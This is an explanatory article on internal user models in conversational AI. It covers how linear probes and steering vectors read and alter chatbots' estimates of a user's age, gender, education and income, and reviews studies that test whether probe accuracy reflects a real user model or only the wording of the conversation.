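# Internal user models in conversational AI and the probes that read them

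## What an internal user model is

An internal user model is the information about a user that a chatbot's neural network carries in its internal numbers during a conversation and that affects its answers. It can include estimates of the user's age, gender, education or income, even when the user has mentioned none of these, and the estimates may be wrong. The user model forms inside the language model, which is the whole system that produces text by predicting one piece after another.

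*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for travel recommendations. When the researchers change only the network's internal estimate of the user's income, from middle to low, the recommendations shift towards cheaper options. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* describes a starker case, in which a chat model answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii after its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status was lowered. The user's words stay the same in such experiments, so the difference in the answers has to come from the change inside the network.

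### The person, the belief and the statement

Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A language model may well give the rate for the euro, and if the next question is "what is the capital?", it may answer Paris. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the answers would have been about Japan. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that it makes sense to say a model has inferred something about its user when its answers to different questions are consistent with each other and change when the earlier evidence changes.

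Now let the user be a Canadian on holiday. The true attribute, what the user actually is, is Canadian. The model's belief, as its answers reveal it, is French. And if the user asks outright "what nationality am I?", the reply may be that the model has no way of knowing. All three can differ in one conversation, and much confusion in this field comes from measuring one of them and reporting another. ("Belief" is the literature's word. It means a state that guides answers, and it implies no awareness.)

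Researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour need to know its belief about the user, even if that belief is wrong. If the network has mistaken a Canadian user for a Frenchwoman, a readout that returned "Canadian" would be useless for predicting the network's next answer. Choi and colleagues write A(u) for the attribute of the real user u, and h(x) for the network's internal representation of the conversation x. They define a candidate user model as a function of h(x) and judge it against the network's revealed belief rather than A(u). They infer that belief from the network's answers to further questions that depend on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence.

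A belief can also be held in degrees, which Holmov and colleagues represent as a probability distribution over the possible values of an attribute. After some conversation, a model might assign 0.7 to middle income, 0.2 to low and 0.1 to high. Part of the distribution may not come from the conversation at all. Choi and colleagues note that models tend to assume a user is in the United States unless something suggests otherwise.

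The model's answer to a direct question is the easiest of the three to collect but the least dependable guide to the belief, because a chat model may refuse or hedge. Choi and colleagues found that readouts from inside the network often did better than a direct question. Holmov and colleagues prevent evasion by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability that the model gives to each option letter. This is still an answer to a question about the user, so a researcher has to test separately whether the same estimate also guides advice on holidays or clothes.

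### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, for every token. Holmov and colleagues studied three models of modest size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B), in which every token has 4,096 activations at each layer.

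A layer does not replace a token's list. It reads the list, computes something and adds the result:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computes

The running total is called the residual stream. What each layer adds depends on the token's own list of numbers and, through a mechanism called attention, on the lists of earlier tokens. A remark about grandchildren in the first message can therefore affect the numbers at the end of the fifth. The network turns the last token's final list into probabilities for the next word of the answer, so information about the user can influence that word only if it reaches that list.

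In lecture slides, Viégas (2024) drew the simplest version of the idea, in which the user's text enters the early layers, a user model forms in the middle layers, and the late layers produce the output. Nobody builds a separate component for the user model into a language model. If a user model exists, it formed during training, and researchers have to find it among the other things that the same 4,096 numbers encode.

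Geometry makes the search feasible. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning by itself, but a concept can correspond to a direction in this space, which is a particular mixture of many activations. If income has a direction, conversations in which the model treats the user as wealthy give points further along it than conversations in which the model treats the user as poor. Many concepts can share the space, each with its own direction. If two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. The directions for correlated attributes, such as income and education, need not be at right angles.

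### Reading with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. The value of p is one half when z is 0, approaching 1 as z increases and 0 as z decreases.

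As a simple example, suppose a network has only three activations per token, and a probe for high income has weights 1.5, −1.0 and 0.4 and constant −0.6. If a conversation gives the activations 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, then z = 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 2.0, and p, the probe's estimated probability that the user has a high income, is about 0.88. If another conversation gives −0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, then z = −0.3 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −1.6, and p is about 0.17.

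To train a probe, researchers collect conversations labeled with the attribute, run them through the language model, save the activations and adjust the probe's weights until p is near 1 for the high-income conversations and near 0 for the others. The language model does not change. The researchers then score the probe on conversations held out from training. For an attribute with several values, they can train one probe per value and take the value with the highest p. The choice of label matters a good deal, because a probe trained on users' true attributes is trained to detect something slightly different from one trained on the model's own inferences about them.

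The method is deliberately simple. A more powerful classifier could infer the attribute itself from scattered clues in the activations, and we would then learn little about the language model from the classifier's success. A weighted sum is much less able to make such inferences.

However, a probe can score well even if the network has drawn no conclusion about the user. If a user writes "colour" and "organise", the network has to register the spelling to process the words. British spelling is a clue to where someone lives, so a probe may easily predict the user's country from the activations, even if the network has not inferred the country and none of its answers depend on it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, describes two problems with relying on probe scores. The activations cannot contain more information about the user than the text that produced them, so a high score may only reflect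 what the text already reveals. The model also does not always use the information that a probe can decode. To address the first problem, Garg proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach without any activations. When he applied such a floor to four well-known sets of probing results, one of them about user demographics, some of the claims held up and the text itself largely explained others.

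### Steering as a test of cause

No floor can settle whether the network uses the information. For that, researchers intervene. Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the activations while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. The vector may be the probe's own weights, which define a direction, or it may be a difference of averages: Holmov and colleagues take the average internal vector over conversations with users whom the model treats as male, do the same for female, and subtract one from the other.

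In the toy case, subtracting the probe's weights from the first conversation's activations (so v is the list of weights and α is −1) turns 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5 into −0.7, −0.2 and 0.1. The total z falls from 2.0 to −1.41 and p from 0.88 to about 0.20. This drop follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the network ignored that direction altogether. The informative result is the answer that the remaining layers produce from the altered numbers. If the network suggests cheaper travel options, the direction has an effect on the advice. If the advice stays the same, the probe may have been reading a by-product.

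Choi and colleagues therefore require a user model to pass two tests. The readout must agree with the language model's later behaviour, and changing the representation must change that behaviour to match. For example, when the readout moves from female to male, suggestions for formal clothes should move from women's to men's. A representation that passes only the first test may correlate with behaviour without causing it.

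Steering also has weaknesses. Any push to the activations disturbs the network, and Holmov and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length also changed some of the models' answers about the user, so an effect is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of a random push. A strong push can also move the activations outside the range that ordinary conversation produces. It then shows that the direction can influence answers, but not that it does so without intervention. Choi and colleagues concede a deeper difficulty: several different representations could pass both tests, and the "true" internal representation of an attribute may not be well defined. They settle for a readout that predicts what the model will do, including under interventions, which is a modest standard but gives "user model" a meaning that experiments can check.

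### The proposal of 2023

The idea of looking for a user model and showing it to the user goes back to a conversation in Portuguese between ChatGPT and Fernanda Viégas, a Harvard computer scientist and native speaker. According to Weaver (2025) in *Inside the Black Box*, Viégas asked ChatGPT in 2023 what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. She and her long-time collaborator Martin Wattenberg began to wonder whether the system had an internal model of gender, and what else it might be inferring.

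Viégas and Wattenberg's essay *The System Model and the User Model* (2023) starts from what they call the world model hypothesis, the idea that important parts of a neural network's behaviour depend on interpretable representations of some part of its world. As support, they cite earlier findings, including that a network trained only on records of Othello games formed an implicit representation of the board. They conjecture that a chatbot has two such representations that matter to almost everyone who uses it. The User Model represents the person, and the System Model represents the chatbot itself, including whether it is producing fiction or fact. They argue that both should be displayed on a dashboard beside the conversation, much as a car displays its speed and fuel.

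Their User Model was broader than a list of demographic facts. It could include a judgement of the user, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone that he had "not been a good user". It could also include the user's state of mind, though they expected basic attributes such as age and nationality to matter more. They did not expect the model to be accurate or stable. They saw the sudden switch from "he" to "she" as a reason to have a display, since a user who sees that the system has not determined whether they are a child or an adult can tell it.

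Viégas and Wattenberg called their essay's argument tentative and untested. They had not run user studies or found specific evidence of a User Model in any large system. They also raised an objection to their own example. The word "dress" goes with feminine forms in the training text, so a large enough table of word statistics would make the same switch without representing the user. Only looking inside the network could distinguish the two explanations. They had no access to ChatGPT's activations, so they left that check to readers at OpenAI in a footnote.

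The first essay speculated that ChatGPT has a model of gender in every language. Two years later, in *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) write more firmly that it "appears to" have one. They cite work from their own laboratory as a sign that finding and using such features may be feasible, though their group built its prototype on LLaMA, a Meta model whose activations anyone can read, rather than on ChatGPT.

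## Linear probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status

The Harvard group could carry out the check that Viégas and Wattenberg, both members of the team, had been unable to make on ChatGPT, because it used an open model, Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the chat model's activations to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard called TalkTuner shows the probes' estimates beside the conversation. On held-out conversations, the best probes picked the right value between 94% and 98% of the time. How to interpret those figures depends a good deal on how the team made the conversations and which token the probes read.

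### The conversations

Chat logs are seldom labeled with the user's age or income, so Chen and colleagues generated labeled conversations. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, played users with an assigned trait, such as being an older adult or having low socioeconomic status. This produced 13,900 conversations. Garg, who later reanalysed the released files, reports 2,900 to 4,500 per attribute.

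The probes classified age as child, adolescent, adult or older adult; education as some schooling, high school, or college or more; socioeconomic status as lower, middle or upper; and gender as female or male. According to Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the team first included a non-binary category but removed it after finding numerous problems in the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, including a conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The two gender options therefore reflect a limit of the data and don't show which categories Llama-2-Chat itself distinguishes.

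The researchers labeled each conversation with the role they had assigned to the simulated user, so the probes learned to predict that attribute rather than how Llama-2-Chat represented the user. If a simulated adolescent writes like an adult and the model represents them as one, a probe that outputs "adult" is scored as wrong.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, a stronger model, to check whether the role-play had worked. Its labels matched the assigned ones for 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender conversations and 95% of the socioeconomic status conversations. Chen and colleagues report no figure for education, and Garg found no conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat in the released education data.

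A more serious objection, from *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), is that the Harvard conversations convey the user's attribute mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. With such data, we can't tell whether a probe detects an estimate of the user's gender or a stereotypically female topic. Using Llama-2-Chat to write some of the conversations may make this worse, because the probes read activations from the same model. If it associates old age with gardening, its simulated older adults will talk about gardens, and a probe might detect that association more easily than the model's response to a real pensioner.

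### Training the probes

Llama-2-Chat-13B has 40 layers, and its residual stream contains 5,120 numbers for each token. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of twelve probes at every layer, one for each possible value against all the others (child or not, adolescent or not, and so on).

The probes for one attribute are independent, so their outputs need not add up to 1. For example, the four age probes might give 0.05 for child, 0.30 for adolescent, 0.80 for adult and 0.35 for older adult on a conversation. The prediction is then "adult", and the 0.80 is the adult probe's confidence rather than a share of a total.

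Training looks for the weights that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅₁₂₀²)

where the sum runs over the N training conversations, y is 1 if the conversation has the value in question and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probe's output. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, L2 regularization, penalises large weights, and the constant λ sets how heavily.

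Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the conversations, which on Garg's counts is at most 3,600 for any attribute, and each probe has 5,120 weights. With more weights than examples, some weighted sum will almost always separate the training conversations perfectly, even if someone shuffles the labels at random. High accuracy on the training conversations is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. The penalty discourages solutions that depend on the quirks of individual conversations, and accuracy on the remaining 20% shows whether the probe has found a pattern that extends beyond its training examples. Those conversations came from the same two role-playing models, however, so they don't test the probe on a different kind of user.

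### The added sentence

The researchers also had to decide which token's activations to read.

The reading probes use a sentence added to the end of the conversation in the chatbot's voice: "I think the [attribute] of this user is", with the name of the attribute filled in. The probe reads the activations at the sentence's last token, where the network has to predict the next word. After "I think the age of this user is", the next words would naturally be about age. To predict them well, the network has to use attention to gather whatever evidence of age the conversation contains at that token.

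The control probes read the activations at the last token of the user's latest message, without the sentence, just as the network is about to start its reply. The network isn't prompted for information about the user at that point. If the activations there encode the user's age, the network has represented it while preparing to answer an ordinary request, perhaps for a recipe or a travel plan.

The control position is more relevant for deciding whether a network has an internal user model, because such a model by definition has to affect the network's answers. The sentence added for the reading probe might lead a network to work out the user's age when it would never do so in normal use. The reading probe therefore measures something close to what the model would say if asked to guess.

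Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández show how close by using the same sentence without a trained classifier. They look directly at the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and compute the word's surprisal,

surprisal = −log P(word),

which is low for words the model expects. If "female" has a lower surprisal than "male" and "non-binary" after "I think the gender of this user is", they count the model as assuming a woman. This requires no labeled conversations for training. It does depend on the model having a suitable word ready, whereas a probe can pick up information that the network wouldn't put into words.

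Chen and colleagues kept separate probes for reading and controlling the user model because the probes that read it most accurately didn't provide the most effective control, according to Chen's *Demo of our TalkTuner system*. Earlier work on chatbots' representations of their own states had found the same. This may be because training a probe can select any direction that separates the groups, including one that the later layers don't use. The control probes also learn their direction at a point much closer to the start of the reply. Chen and colleagues used the control probes in their steering experiments, where changing the activations changed the chatbot's answers.

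### How accurate the probes were

The table gives the best accuracy on the held-out conversations for each attribute.

| Attribute | Values | GPT-4's agreement with the label | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 88% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | female, male | 93% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college or more | not reported | 0.96 | 0.93 |
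| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper | 95% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the released data, always guessing the most common value would be right about a quarter of the time for age, a third for education and socioeconomic status, and half for gender. All the probes do far better. The gender probe is the least accurate, even though gender has the fewest values and the highest baseline.

The control probes trail the reading probes by two or three points. On Garg's counts a 20% split leaves roughly 580 to 900 conversations per attribute, so the difference amounts to between about 12 and 27 conversations. The gap is the same way round for all four attributes, which suggests that the added sentence does help, but only a little. Most of what the reading probes find is also there when nobody has asked about the user. That is probably the most interesting result in the table, since it answers part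 of the worry about the leading question. (All the figures are slightly flattering, because the best layer for each attribute was the best on these same held-out conversations.)

The probes were most accurate on age, but GPT-4 was less accurate on age than on gender or socioeconomic status. The probes matched the assigned age label ten percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. One possible explanation is that the line between an adolescent and an adult is a convention, and the probes were trained on thousands of examples of where the role-playing models drew it, while GPT-4 presumably had to rely on what it had learned about how people of different ages write. Another is that the assigned role added cues to the text that a reader would hardly associate with age, such as stock phrases that GPT-3.5 uses whenever it plays a child. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations.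 There is some reason to suspect the second, because Garg found that a classifier given only the words of these conversations scores about as high as the probes.

### What the rise with depth shows

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that their probes might only be reading the text. They reply that the probes become more accurate at deeper layers. If the probes relied only on the words, the argument goes, a probe at an early layer, close to the raw text, should do about as well as one at a later layer. Since it does worse, the later layers must have computed something about the user that was not available in the raw text.

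The observation is correct, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the probes read only one token. A reading probe for age reads the last token of the added sentence, which is "is" in every conversation. Before the first layer, that token's list of numbers is identical for a child and a pensioner, so a probe can do no better than guess the most common value, even when the text makes the user's age obvious. Any useful information has to arrive from earlier tokens through attention. Accuracy therefore starts at the level of guessing and can only rise, whether or not the network infers anything about the user. The control probes start from a similar position, since the end of a user's message contains little information about the user by itself.

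A linear probe's accuracy at predicting age can rise with depth even if the network makes no inference about age. This would happen in a network whose attention only averaged the vectors of all the earlier words and added the result to the last token, a little more completely at each layer. If a user mentioned grandchildren, a pension and a hip operation, the average would contain traces of all three, and the probe would learn to associate them with older adults. It would be doing roughly what it could have done with a list of the words.

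A fairer comparison would give the early layers the same access to the conversation, for example by training a probe on the average of the first-layer activations over all tokens. If a probe on a single late token clearly beat this one, the later layers would have added something. Another comparison would use a network of the same design with random weights. Garg cites earlier research in which probes reached high accuracy on random networks, so a probe on a trained model should beat one on an untrained copy before its accuracy is attributed to training.

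The rise in probe accuracy shows only that, by the later layers, information correlated with the user's attributes has reached the token from which the network produces its next word, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The information must reach that token before it can affect the answer. If the probes had done no better than chance at every layer, there would have been little evidence for a user model, though the information might still have been present in a form that linear probes miss.

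### One model, synthetic users, separate attributes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their work. They studied a single model, trained their probes on synthetic conversations, and treated the attributes as independent of each other.

Treating attributes as independent can cause errors because they are correlated in both real and simulated people. If the older adults in the data tend to talk about investments and second homes, an age probe can improve its score by relying on signs of wealth. It would then overestimate the age of a rich teenager. The researchers assigned attributes one at a time, so the age conversations provide no way to hold wealth fixed while varying age. The design also does not ensure that the separate estimates are consistent, so a dashboard built on them could show a user as a child with a college degree.

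The data were synthetic, so the probes might not work on real people. In a user study with 19 participants, the probes' average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78% after six turns of conversation, well below the validation scores but far above guessing.

A fourth limit matters when the probes run on a live dashboard. Every simulated user in the training data had an assigned attribute that the role-playing model was meant to express, so the probes were never trained to recognize a lack of evidence. When someone opens with a request to fix a line of code, the age probes still score one of the four age groups highest.

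### Similar probes on later models

Later work has done the most to address the limitation to one model. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández trained probes at every layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 7B. They kept the Harvard group's added sentence but replaced the role-played conversations with short introductions from a template. Some introductions state the attribute outright ("I am a 16-year-old"). Others say nothing about the user and are labelled "no information", so the probe does not have to assign every user to a group. The attributes were age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, with between 442 and 1,282 introductions for each.

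These probes reached 100% accuracy before the second half of the layers in all three models. That score alone means almost nothing, because the introduction contains the answer. The design is useful when the probes are applied to other conversations, because stereotypes cannot have shaped the training labels. However, after users had stated their age and then discussed neutral subjects for six rounds, the probe for OLMo identified the age group only 67% of the time. The correct age group still had the lowest surprisal in about 90% of conversations. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the probe, which was trained only on introductions, rather than to the model losing information about the user.

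The option to abstain was also less reliable later in a conversation. Right after an uninformative introduction, the probes consistently returned "no information". As the conversation continued without any clue to the user's age, the probes for Llama and Gemma shifted to "child". The models may assume a young user by default, or the probes may be misreading activations unlike those they were trained on. A perfect score on one-line introductions can't show which explanation is correct.

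Holmov and colleagues extended the range of attributes to 13, with 44 possible values between them, and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used one multinomial probe per attribute instead of a separate probe for each value. It computes a weighted sum z for every value k and converts them all together:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The K probabilities then add up to 1, so evidence for one value is evidence against the others. This fits the idea of a belief as a probability distribution better than the Harvard design does. The researchers also gave rare values more weight in training so that a probe couldn't do well by predicting only the common ones. Some values still had too few training examples, so the researchers excluded three to six of the 44 from the evaluation, depending on the model.

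Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two collections of real conversations, whose participants had reported their own demographics. The collections contained 8,011 and 26,521 conversations. At each layer, they trained one probe per attribute on all the groups in the data and another on equal numbers from two groups. With one exception, in at least some of the later layers the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group. However, the scores were low, with the best macro F1, which counts every group equally, around 40 out of 100 with all groups and around 70 with two. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

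They conclude that these models do not clearly represent the user's demographics in a linear form. This differs sharply from the 0.98 result, but the models and the measure changed along with the data, and the labels now describe people who weren't trying to sound like a particular kind of person.

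## Do the probes read a user model or only the wording?

To simulate a male user for the Harvard data, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write a conversation between a man and an AI assistant and added: "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Any conversation that follows this instruction contains words that suggest the user is a man, so a probe may score well simply because traces of those words remain in the activations.

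The rise in accuracy with depth doesn't resolve this objection. Garg tested it more directly by computing a floor, or wording baseline, which is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the text of the conversations Chen and colleagues released. If that classifier predicts the attributes as well as the probes do, a user model isn't needed to explain the probes' scores.

### A classifier that uses only the text

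Garg built his wording baseline from n-grams, which are short runs of words or characters. He used single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and strings of two to four characters. For example, "my grandson" yields the words "my" and "grandson", the pair "my grandson", and fragments such as "gra", "rand" and "son". The fragments capture spelling habits and word endings that whole words would miss.

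Each n-gram then gets a number, its TF-IDF weight, which is high if the n-gram is frequent in one conversation and rare in the others. The details vary between implementations, but the usual form is

weight = (count in this conversation) × log(N / number of conversations containing it)

where N is the total number of conversations. If "grandson" occurs twice in a conversation and appears in 40 of 4,000 conversations, its weight is 2 × log(100), or about 9.2. A word that appears in every conversation gets a weight of 0, because log(1) = 0.

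A linear classifier predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of these numbers, just as a probe does from activations. Garg also tried more flexible classifiers, but the linear one did best in every comparison. The linear classifier contains no language model and learns which strings go with which users only from a few thousand labelled conversations.

| Attribute | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Baseline on the user's messages only | Baseline trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
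|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's accuracy lies within the baseline's 95% interval. The reading probes' largest lead over the baseline is two points, for gender, or about ten of the 480 validation conversations that Chen and colleagues list for that attribute. The control probes all score below the baseline, and for age and education they fall below its 95% interval.

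The result for education is the most surprising. Chen and colleagues reported no agreement figure for it because GPT-4 confused middle school with high school and could not determine a user's education unless the user stated it. Yet a classifier that only counts strings is right 97% of the time. As with age, this may be because the role-playing model draws its own line between the categories or because it uses stock phrases, and a probe could use either.

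The baseline does about as well on the user's messages alone, so the cues are in what the simulated user writes rather than in the chatbot's replies. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. He concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the text. This explains the drop for socioeconomic status well, since a baseline trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reaches 0.97, against 0.90 for one trained on GPT-3.5's. It doesn't explain the drop for gender, where the two figures are 0.77 and 0.76. Wording is therefore a poorer guide to gender in Llama-2-Chat's conversations, whichever model wrote the training examples.

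Those conversations would be a good test of the probes. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's users still identified the gender of 95% of Llama-2-Chat's users, it would have to be using information that the wording classifier lacks. Chen and colleagues published accuracies only for the pooled data, so there is no probe score to compare with the wording classifier's 0.76.

### Headroom

To put a probe's lead on a common scale, Garg divides it by the largest lead that was possible, which he calls the headroom:

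U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the wording baseline, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the whole conversation. The formula uses R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, for continuous quantities and accuracy for categories such as gender. A value of 0 means that the probe predicts no better than the wording baseline, and 1 means that it predicts as well as the ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which is perfect prediction.

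For the gender reading probe, the rounded figures give

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

and Garg reports 0.27 from the unrounded ones. The probe therefore recovers roughly a quarter of the headroom. But the estimate is very unstable. If the floor is really 0.89, the bottom of its interval, U rises to 0.45, and if it is 0.94, U is 0. The ceiling matters as much. GPT-4 agreed with only 93% of the gender labels, so some conversations may not reveal the assigned gender at all. With a ceiling of 0.95 instead of 1, U would be 0.67. For the education reading probe, a deficit of about one point becomes a U of −0.24. Garg advises readers to compare the raw accuracies instead, because U mostly reflects how little headroom there is.

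### What the comparison leaves open

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The text reveals the user's attribute by design, so probes could get these accuracies from a network with an excellent estimate of the user or from one with none.

The control probes' lower scores are not evidence against a user model. The labels are the assigned roles, so a probe that read the network's estimates perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever those estimates were wrong. A wording classifier does not have this problem because it is trained to predict the labels themselves.

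A case from the same paper shows how much the choice of label can matter. Garg examined a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when the opponent captures them. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, while a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored later captures was right 80% of the time. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the captures, though the results with the colour labels alone suggested otherwise. Llama-2-Chat might likewise sort its users in a way that the labels "some schooling", "high school" and "college or more" don't match.

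Garg says that a proper test needs data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. No dataset can meet this requirement literally, because the network can infer the attribute only from the text, but researchers can use cues whose meaning a simple classifier cannot learn from its training examples. For instance, they could train the probe and the baseline classifier on older users who mention pensions and grandchildren, then test both on users who remember watching the first moon landing. Nothing in the baseline's training examples would link the moon landing to old age, but a language model could infer the users' age from the date of the landing.

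Probes for truth have passed a test of this kind. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation. In Garg's comparison, these probes were 97% accurate, while a wording baseline trained on the same statements did no better than chance, at 49%.

Another option is to compare the accuracy of a classifier that uses only n-grams with one that uses n-grams and activations. Garg did this for Othello, where adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 points with the "mine" and "theirs" labels but not with the colour labels. He reports no such test for user attributes.

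### Conversations with real people

Real users are a harder test because nobody has told them to sound like their age or gender. The probes averaged 78% accuracy in the Harvard user study. Chen and colleagues report that all 19 participants had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a display that always showed "adult, female, college or more" would have averaged at least 82%. The study is too small to be strong evidence either way, but it doesn't show that the probes work on real users.

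Neplenbroek and colleagues used far more people in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. One of their two collections, PRISM, comes from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models. In about 3,100 of the conversations, participants could talk about anything, and in the rest they had to pick something controversial or related to their values. The other collection, the Community Alignment Dataset, comes from 1,220 people in India and the United States. About three quarters of its conversations began with a line the organisers provided, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry.

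The probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did better than guessing, but their scores were low. Their best macro F1 was about 70, while guessing would score about 50. Even that score comes from an easier task with two equally large groups, often from opposite ends of a scale. For age in PRISM, the probes had to distinguish people aged 18 to 24 from people over 55, with everyone in between left out.

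Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether a stronger model could do better by giving the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to choose the user's group for each of seven attributes, and it answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations. The scores below are micro F1, which is essentially the percentage of correct answers when each user belongs to one group.

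| Attribute | Random guess | Always the largest group | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 50.0 | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Gender | 33.3 | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| Marital status | 25.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Religion | 25.0 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Age | 33.3 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Ethnicity | 25.0 | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Education | 33.3 | 59.7 | 33.0 |

Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes on which Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group. It chose common groups too often and never judged a user to be 55 or older. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computation, so it might do better with reasoning on. They did not probe its activations, so its answers are evidence about what a capable model can or will say about a user, which may differ from what it represents.

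These results suggest that chat models don't routinely form accurate demographic profiles from one ordinary conversation. They are weaker evidence about whether the models form profiles at all. The probes were scored against the participants' own labels, so a model that confidently took a retired engineer for a student would lower the score even though it had a user model. The conversations may also contain too little information. If someone asks about cafes because a researcher supplied the question, the opening may not reveal their age, and in Garg's terms the ceiling is then low. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the probes with guessing rather than with a wording baseline, so even the modest success may come from words that some groups use more often.

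Training the probes on explicit statements about the user doesn't solve the problem. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained this way scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar text, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when used to predict a model's own beliefs in natural conversations.

### What topic explains

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested what drives the advice users get. They appended 50 questions from each of five domains (salary, government benefits, medical care, law and politics) to the conversations and recorded the answers of Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen3.6 27B. Where the salary the models told users to ask for differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

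The researchers then tried to predict the answers from the users' demographics, the topic, and features such as emotion, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. In the Community Alignment conversations, all the features together explained about 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. Llama tended to suggest higher salaries in conversations about luxury travel and lower ones in conversations about budgets or job hunting.

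The topic that PRISM users had discussed affected the salaries Gemma recommended to them much more than their demographic group did. When two users had discussed different topics, their recommended salaries differed by $1,677 on average if they belonged to the same group and by $1,681 if they didn't. When they had discussed the same topic, the differences were $1,483 and $1,508.

Conversation topic correlates with user demographics. Younger PRISM participants talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15%, so topic is a limited proxy for demographics.

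None of this rules out a user model. A model that recommends a higher salary after a chat about luxury hotels may well have inferred that the user is rich. Neither collection records the participants' income, and the regression would show an effect of topic whether the words about hotels affect the salary directly or through an estimate of the user's wealth. Other associations are harder to explain by a sensible estimate of the user. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

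### Probes that beat a word count

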